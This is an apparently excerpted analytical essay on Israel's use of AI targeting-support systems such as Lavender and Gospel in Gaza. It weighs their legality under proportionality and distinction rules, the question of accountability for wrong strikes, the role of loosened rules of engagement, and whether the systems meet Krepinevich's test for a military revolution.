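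Misidentification makes the balance worse. If the army carried out ten strikes on junior suspects, each with 15 expected civilian deaths, and one suspect in ten was wrongly marked, it would expect to kill 150 bystanders. Fifteen of them, along with the misidentified man, would die in a strike that brought no military advantage. A commander who knows the error rate should reduce the advantage he expects from each strike accordingly.

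The standard is vague. Andersin describes a 2020 experiment in which legal experts from 11 countries, military officers and laypeople judged proportionality. The academic and military experts could not agree on the highest acceptable number of civilian deaths. This vagueness gives commanders considerable discretion and makes it hard to prove a violation from an estimate of civilian deaths alone, but they must still weigh expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage.

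### How far the defence of these systems goes

No rule in the laws of war prohibits decision-support systems as such. Human Rights Watch agrees that the Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons. Andersin notes that some lawyers go further, arguing that an army with facial recognition may be *required* to use it because it must do everything feasible to verify a target.

Supporters also expect practical benefits, which *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) summarises as faster processing, fewer human errors and less harm to civilians. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, thinks AI could help armies improve their record, but she wants people to remain accountable (*Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). Wolf sees no inherent reason why software must make more mistakes than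 people.

The law also does not demand certainty. Wolf points out that a soldier's uniform is itself only a sign that he belongs to an enemy army, and that militants in Gaza often do not wear one. Several weak signs together may be strong enough evidence. Raising the standard of proof has a military disadvantage, which Wolf illustrates with a system that is right about 99% of the people it marks but misses half of the militants.

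Courts also judge a commander on what he could have known at the time. In *Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who relies in good faith on a well-prepared file has not necessarily broken the law if the file turns out to be wrong.

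These replies convincingly answer the claim that Lavender was illegal however the army used it, but they are a much weaker defense of the 20-second check. Commanders reportedly had the 10% error rate available to them, and reasonable use of information would include opening the intelligence behind a name. Andersin says in the Lieber Institute post that such a check cannot satisfy the principle of distinction "under any circumstances". That is slightly too strong, because a quick final look could be lawful if another analyst had already verified the target properly. The officers say nobody had done this for junior suspects.

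If the officers' account is right, the army probably breached its duty to take precautions and very likely attacked some civilians after inadequate checks. Using Lavender would not by itself have been unlawful if, as the army says, each target was examined independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, judged that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy, which fits the officers' account better.

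### The finding that 83% of the dead were civilians

In August 2025, the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database of named Hamas and Islamic Jihad fighters. As of May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health authorities had counted around 53,000 deaths by then. If everyone else killed was a civilian, about 83% of the dead were civilians.

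The army did not dispute the database's existence when +972 and Local Call first asked about it. It later told the *Guardian* that figures in the article were incorrect and did not reflect the data in its systems, but did not say which ones.

The percentage could be too high if the army killed fighters whose names it did not know, or too low if some people in the database were not fighters or many civilians remained uncounted under rubble. The source is still unusually valuable because the count of dead fighters came from the army's own intelligence, not from Hamas or anonymous witnesses.

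The percentage of civilians among the dead does not show how much of the killing was due to Lavender. The total covers 19 months and includes deaths from ground fighting, shelling and strikes on buildings that Gospel or human analysts proposed. Even for air strikes on suspected militants, the percentage does not separate mistaken identity from high limits on permitted civilian deaths. If every strike killed one correctly identified fighter and five of his neighbours, 83% of the dead would be civilians even though Lavender had made no mistakes. To measure Lavender's effect, investigators would need a list of the strikes that began with a Lavender name and a record of who died in each.

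### Who answers for a wrong strike

Israel as a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever software they use. Deciding which individuals are responsible is harder. Andersin places the main burden on the commander, who must still be able to make a correct assessment even if the software gives him a false estimate. Human Rights Watch says the owners, developers and users of such tools ultimately bear responsibility, and that acting on the tools' output without sufficient scrutiny could amount to a war crime.

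A criminal court would have to prove what each person knew and intended, and carelessness alone is usually not enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may have believed, wrongly, that his superiors had found a lawful way to use the list. Anyone who approved the list after seeing the error rate knew more and had the authority to order better checks. Proof of such an approval would be much stronger evidence than any single reviewer's conduct.

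Investigators would also need to find out why a civilian was on the list. Developers might have chosen bad training examples, someone might have lowered the threshold, or an officer might have ignored a warning in the file. Unless the army kept records of the score, the threshold and the data behind each name, investigators may be unable to tell which of these happened. Human Rights Watch describes this as an accountability gap, widened by military secrecy and by private suppliers whose systems outsiders cannot inspect.

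The problem extends beyond Israel. On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the US Department of Defense had issued no official statement four and a half months later. Without one, the public cannot establish who made the decision or what part software played in it.

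In June 2026, states discussed military AI more broadly at informal exchanges in Geneva, which a UN General Assembly resolution had provided for in December 2025. Before the exchanges began, Human Rights Watch asked states to disclose the role of AI in their use of force, and to stop using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until they had agreed on safeguards. These would include limiting a system's speed and scale to what its users can think through.

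A separate process under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concerns autonomous weapons. Article 36, a campaign group, urged states to start negotiating a treaty at the convention's 2026 review conference and to give specific attention to AI-led targeting. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would probably not cover Lavender, since a person approved each target. The moratorium that Human Rights Watch proposed is meant to cover such systems, but its reach would depend largely on the meaning of "basis", because the Israeli army already says that neither Gospel nor Lavender is ever the sole basis for a target.

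## Whether AI changed the character of war

The character of war is the way armies fight in a given period, as distinct from what all wars have in common. It changes slightly whenever armies adopt a better rifle. Occasionally it changes so much that armies start to lose if they fail to adapt, and military writers call such a change a revolution in military affairs. The idea came from Soviet writing in the 1970s and 1980s. The American defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich set out an influential version in his 1994 *National Interest* article "Cavalry to Computer".

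Krepinevich says a military revolution needs new technology, military systems built on it, new ways of operating, and organisations that have changed to suit. Together these must produce a dramatic rise in what armed forces can do, often tenfold or more, and none is enough alone. Cannon, for example, were on European battlefields in significant numbers for almost a century before they transformed sieges in the 1420s. In 1940 the British and French had about as many tanks as the Germans, of similar quality. Germany still conquered France in six weeks, mainly because it had worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together and had built the units to do it.

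This is a demanding test. Gospel and Lavender could fail it and still have changed how Israel fought in Gaza.

### Three explanations of the campaign

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that AI removed the limit on finding targets. He begins with a cabinet discussion held about 48 hours into the war and later described in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi answered that the army had not approved that many. Netanyahu replied that targets did not matter to him and told Halevi to "bring down buildings".

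Ben Daniel, who calls the war a genocide, argues that Israel's leaders already intended mass killing but that the army's procedures could not produce targets fast enough without AI. He says AI also let officers present a mass bombardment as thousands of separate decisions, each of which looked legally defensible. He thinks the wholesale killing of suspected junior militants with their families was possible only with AI. He also doubts that better targeting saves lives, because as Israeli bombs became more accurate, their accuracy was used to justify more bombing, and unintended deaths increased.

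The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument in early 2024, writing that supporters had long defended data-driven targeting as more precise, but that its purpose in Gaza became faster destruction. She quotes the army spokesman Daniel Hagari as saying that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". Suchman traces the technology to the "network-centric warfare" of the 1990s, a project to link sensors, weapons and troops through shared data, and so treats Gaza as a change of purpose within an existing programme.

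Other critics of the bombing focus more on the people who ordered it. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, said that how an army uses these systems comes down to "human decisions". Brian Merchant, a technology reporter, said AI gives armies a rationale for violence they already wanted. The article also mentions that bulldozers levelled schools and hospitals, which required no targeting software. RUSI says similar software could, in theory, compare weapons and locations to find the option that harms the fewest civilians. In RUSI's view, the army chose speed instead, and people alone are to blame for any inaccuracy.

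RUSI's conclusion about blame and Ben Daniel's about cause can both be true, because an officer can be fully responsible for a strike that he could not have ordered without the software. Ben Daniel and Merchant also agree that the intention came first, so the remaining dispute is over how much of it Israel could have carried out without AI.

Krepinevich's assessment of the 1991 Gulf War also gives reason to doubt that there was any revolution in Gaza. The United States and its allies won the Gulf War quickly and overwhelmingly, but he thought it failed his test for a revolution because American forces showed no dramatic change in doctrine and no major new organisations. They dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs, roughly as many as they had over Southeast Asia in 1972. The Gaza campaign has a weaker claim than the Gulf War because it was long and did not produce a decisive result.

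Gaza also suited these tools unusually well. It is small and enclosed, and RUSI describes Israel's intelligence network there as one of the densest in any modern conflict zone, with decades of archived data. The militants had no real air defences, so aircraft could watch almost constantly. The same software would have much less data against an enemy that could shoot down drones and protect its communications.

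### What drove the bombing

Ben Daniel gives enough figures to compare the pace of the bombing with 2014.

| Period | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 48 hours of the war | 1,500 | 750 |
| Following 33 days | 13,500 | about 410 |
| First 35 days in total | 15,000 | about 430 |
| 51-day war of 2014 | fewer than 7,500 | fewer than 150 |

The army struck fastest in the first two days, when it could still draw on its prewar target bank. AI might have helped fill that bank, but new AI-generated targets cannot explain the initial pace. The pace over the next month, about 410 targets a day, is harder to explain, because in 2014 the army ran out of valuable targets after three weeks at no more than half that rate.

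Even if Halevi had almost 5,000 approved targets left after the first 1,500, the army needed at least 8,500 more by 10 November. That is about 260 a day, more than two and a half times the 100 a day that his predecessor Kochavi had credited to the army's targeting "machine" in 2021. (This assumes the army counted each target once.) Better software could explain the difference, but so could looser rules. Halevi was short of *approved* targets, and a militant's home that analysts already knew about could become one as soon as the army accepted more civilian deaths. Ground troops presumably also found targets.

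The *New York Times* investigation of December 2024 is the best evidence on those rules. It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or vet targets, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. The army let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike, and removed a limit on the total number of civilians a day's strikes could put at risk. It tightened the rules from November 2023, halving the number of civilians officers could endanger in attacks on low-level targets, but the rules remained far looser than before the war. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, in earlier wars with Hamas the army normally allowed strikes only if it expected no civilian casualties, though officers could sometimes risk five civilians and, rarely, ten.

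In a published reply, the IDF (2025) denied giving sweeping authority to endanger 20 civilians per strike and said its thresholds only determine who must approve an attack. It accepted that in some phases officers lacked the time or resources for certain ways of estimating civilian harm, but said this was lawful. Three of the officers interviewed had said that some units treated a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. The IDF said it knew of no such cases and that they would breach its protocols.

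The army also said in its reply that the aim of completely dismantling Hamas "dictated" the scope and pace of the attacks. The army and its critics therefore agree that leaders' decisions set the scale of the bombing, but disagree about whether those decisions were justified.

In October 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published accounts from four more soldiers. According to the Palestinian Information Center, a partisan outlet that summarised the investigation in Arabic, a drone operator said that his strike cell could endanger 20 uninvolved people without approval from a senior officer outside the cell. His account fits the army's description of its thresholds, but puts the decision very close to the people carrying out the strike.

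Two of the soldiers described the attack on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023, which was meant to kill the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari. Intelligence staff knew he was in a tunnel under several large buildings, but not which building he was under. The army decided to bring down all of them and gave no warning, so that he could not escape. One soldier said planners expected to harm 250 to 300 people, and that the chief of staff approved the strike himself. The army told Haaretz that its estimates were not in the hundreds, and that tunnels it had not known about made additional buildings collapse. Airwars recorded at least 126 civilian deaths, including 68 children, but this count does not show how many the planners expected.

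The army had already said in January 2025 that it never approved an attack aimed only at one Hamas commander if it expected to endanger more than 100 people. The soldier's account contradicts this unless the army was also aiming at the fighters or tunnels around Biari. Soldiers quoted in n-tv's *Beschlossen, alle Gebäude über dem Tunnel zu zerstören* (2026) said the army accepted many civilian deaths even for militarily insignificant targets, and some spoke of revenge for 7 October.

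### With the same rules and no AI

Much of the bombing would probably have happened without AI. The army did not need Lavender to identify Biari, and better data about his position might have spared some of the buildings. The Forward, summarising the *New York Times* investigation, describes an Islamic Jihad commander who escaped an attack in 2014 after the army gave warnings intended to protect civilians. In 2023 the army struck without warning and killed him along with 20 members of his extended family. He was a known target both times, so in his case the army's precautions had changed.

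Without the software, the army would have had much more difficulty pursuing tens of thousands of junior Hamas members. An intelligence soldier told Haaretz that the army knew almost nothing about Hamas at field level and began locating its members nearly from scratch in October 2023, according to Anadolu's *İsrailli askerler, Gazze Şeridi'nde sivillerin bulunduğu binaları bombalama talimatı aldıklarını itiraf etti*. That seems to conflict with RUSI's view that Israel's intelligence was about as close to perfect as is possible in a modern war. Both could be true if the army had enormous amounts of raw data about Gaza's residents but had never worked out which of them were junior militants. Software is most useful in that situation. Without it, the army could have attacked fewer of these men, or bombed whole areas without naming anyone, as Netanyahu's reported answer seemed to invite. Bombing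 whole areas would have been much harder to present as a series of lawful attacks.

### With AI and the old rules

A list of 37,000 names would have led to far fewer deaths under the old rules, because most attacks on men at home with their families would have exceeded the limit on civilian casualties. Officers would have had to wait until a man was alone, which takes longer and requires better surveillance.

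In the closest real example, the fighting of May 2021, the army was already using AI to find targets but ran out of valuable ones in ten days. The comparison is rough, since Israel had more limited aims then and may have had less capable software. The end of 2023 offers another comparison, because the army tightened its rules from November. RUSI noted in mid-2024 that the rate of civilian deaths had slowed since the first months of the war, and credited international pressure. Evacuations and the changing course of the fighting could also have contributed, but nobody has suggested that the army stopped using the software.

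A made-up example may help explain why the two causes are hard to separate. Suppose analysts could find 1,000 junior militants by hand or 10,000 with software, and the rules allowed the army to bomb 5% of them at home before the war and 60% once it began.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 50 strikes | 600 strikes |
| **With AI** | 500 strikes | 6,000 strikes |

AI alone adds 450 strikes and the new rules alone add 550, but together they add 5,950. Most of the increase depends on having both, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage AI caused.

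This reasoning applies mainly to the strikes on junior suspects, where Ben Daniel's argument is strongest, and not to the destruction of Gaza as a whole. He cites a UN satellite analysis that found about 193,000 damaged or destroyed buildings by July 2025, or 78% of all structures. The army has spoken of "tens of thousands" of targeting missions. If there were 50,000, and they caused all the damage, each would have damaged almost four buildings. Large bombs can do that, but shelling and demolition by ground troops, which do not depend on a list of names, must account for some of the total.

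### What the strikes achieved against Hamas

The army said it aimed to dismantle Hamas's military and governing capabilities completely. By May 2025, its own database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead, including men who died in ground fighting. That is less than 30% of the combined membership of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, if Israel's 2023 estimate for Hamas was right. Also in May, 19 months into the war, the army began another major offensive, which it would hardly have needed if the earlier strikes had been decisive.

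Losing thousands of fighters must have weakened Hamas. Air strikes may also have saved Israeli soldiers from fighting some of these men on the ground, and RUSI thinks this lower risk was a large part of the strikes' appeal. But the software mainly added junior suspects to the target list, whom one intelligence officer called "garbage targets" not worth an expensive bomb. An army can kill many such men without disabling their organisation, especially if the organisation can replace them.

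Krepinevich predicted in 1994 that the next military revolution would let armies find and strike far more targets over a wider area in less time, and that they would then need to know which of those targets to strike. In Gaza, the Israeli army greatly increased the number of targets, but there is little sign that it improved as much at choosing the ones that mattered most.

Ben Daniel would reject this measure of success because he thinks the campaign's purpose was mass killing and destruction. The campaign was effective by that standard, but this would still not show greater fighting power against an armed enemy, which is what Krepinevich's test measures.

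### Gaza and other wars

Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it has recorded in any comparable period anywhere. Those strikes killed at least 2,040 people in total. RUSI compares Israel's reported limits on civilian deaths with the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value" that US forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan. Fixed limits therefore have a precedent, but RUSI says Israel accepted far more civilian deaths than Western armies did.

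The army argues that such comparisons are misleading because no other democracy this century has faced an enemy so well armed, so close, and so deeply embedded among civilians and in tunnels. This is a reasonable objection to comparing casualty totals alone. But if Gaza is as exceptional as the army says, it is also a poor guide to how AI would affect other wars.

Both comparisons are about civilian harm, and neither separates the effect of AI from that of the rules or the terrain. Ben Daniel nevertheless writes that Gaza is where AI warfare leads "wherever it is used". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to doubt so broad a claim, arguing that criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. Gospel and Lavender recommend targets, which lets people hand over part of a decision about who may die. A program that predicts when an aircraft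 needs repairs raises very different problems. Even another targeting system might do much less harm under stricter rules.

The US bombing of the school in Minab, Iran, cannot serve as a second case while software's part in it is unknown.

### Krepinevich's test applied to Gaza

The Gaza war meets the requirement for new technology, because machine learning let the Israeli army search data about most of Gaza's population and rank people faster than analysts could have by hand.

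The army had also built working systems with this technology: Gospel, the tracking programs and, according to the officers, Lavender. These systems changed how the army found targets much more than how it attacked them, since aircraft often dropped ordinary unguided bombs on those targets.

Whether Israel operated in a new way is harder to judge. Pursuing every suspected member at once, instead of a few dozen senior men, was different enough to count as a new kind of campaign. It depended as much on the looser rules as on the software, but Krepinevich never required that technology alone produce the change.

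The army made modest organisational changes. It created its Targets Administrative Division before the war and later gave mid-ranking officers more authority to approve strikes. Krepinevich's examples of organisational change, such as Germany's panzer divisions and the carrier battlegroup, are larger. RUSI also found no indication that the army was feeding lessons from its strikes back into the targeting process, which it would need to do to improve the software.

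The Gaza war falls furthest short on military effectiveness. The army struck targets about three times as fast as in 2014, or somewhat more, well below a tenfold increase. Target production may have grown much more, but a target file is useful only if destroying the target helps defeat the enemy.

Gaza might still be what Krepinevich calls a precursor war, in which new methods appear before armies know how to use them fully. His example is the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, where nearly 500 British tanks broke through the German lines within hours but commanders had made no plans to exploit the gap. The comparison would hold if an army later used similar tools to gain a large advantage over an enemy with air defences and protected communications.
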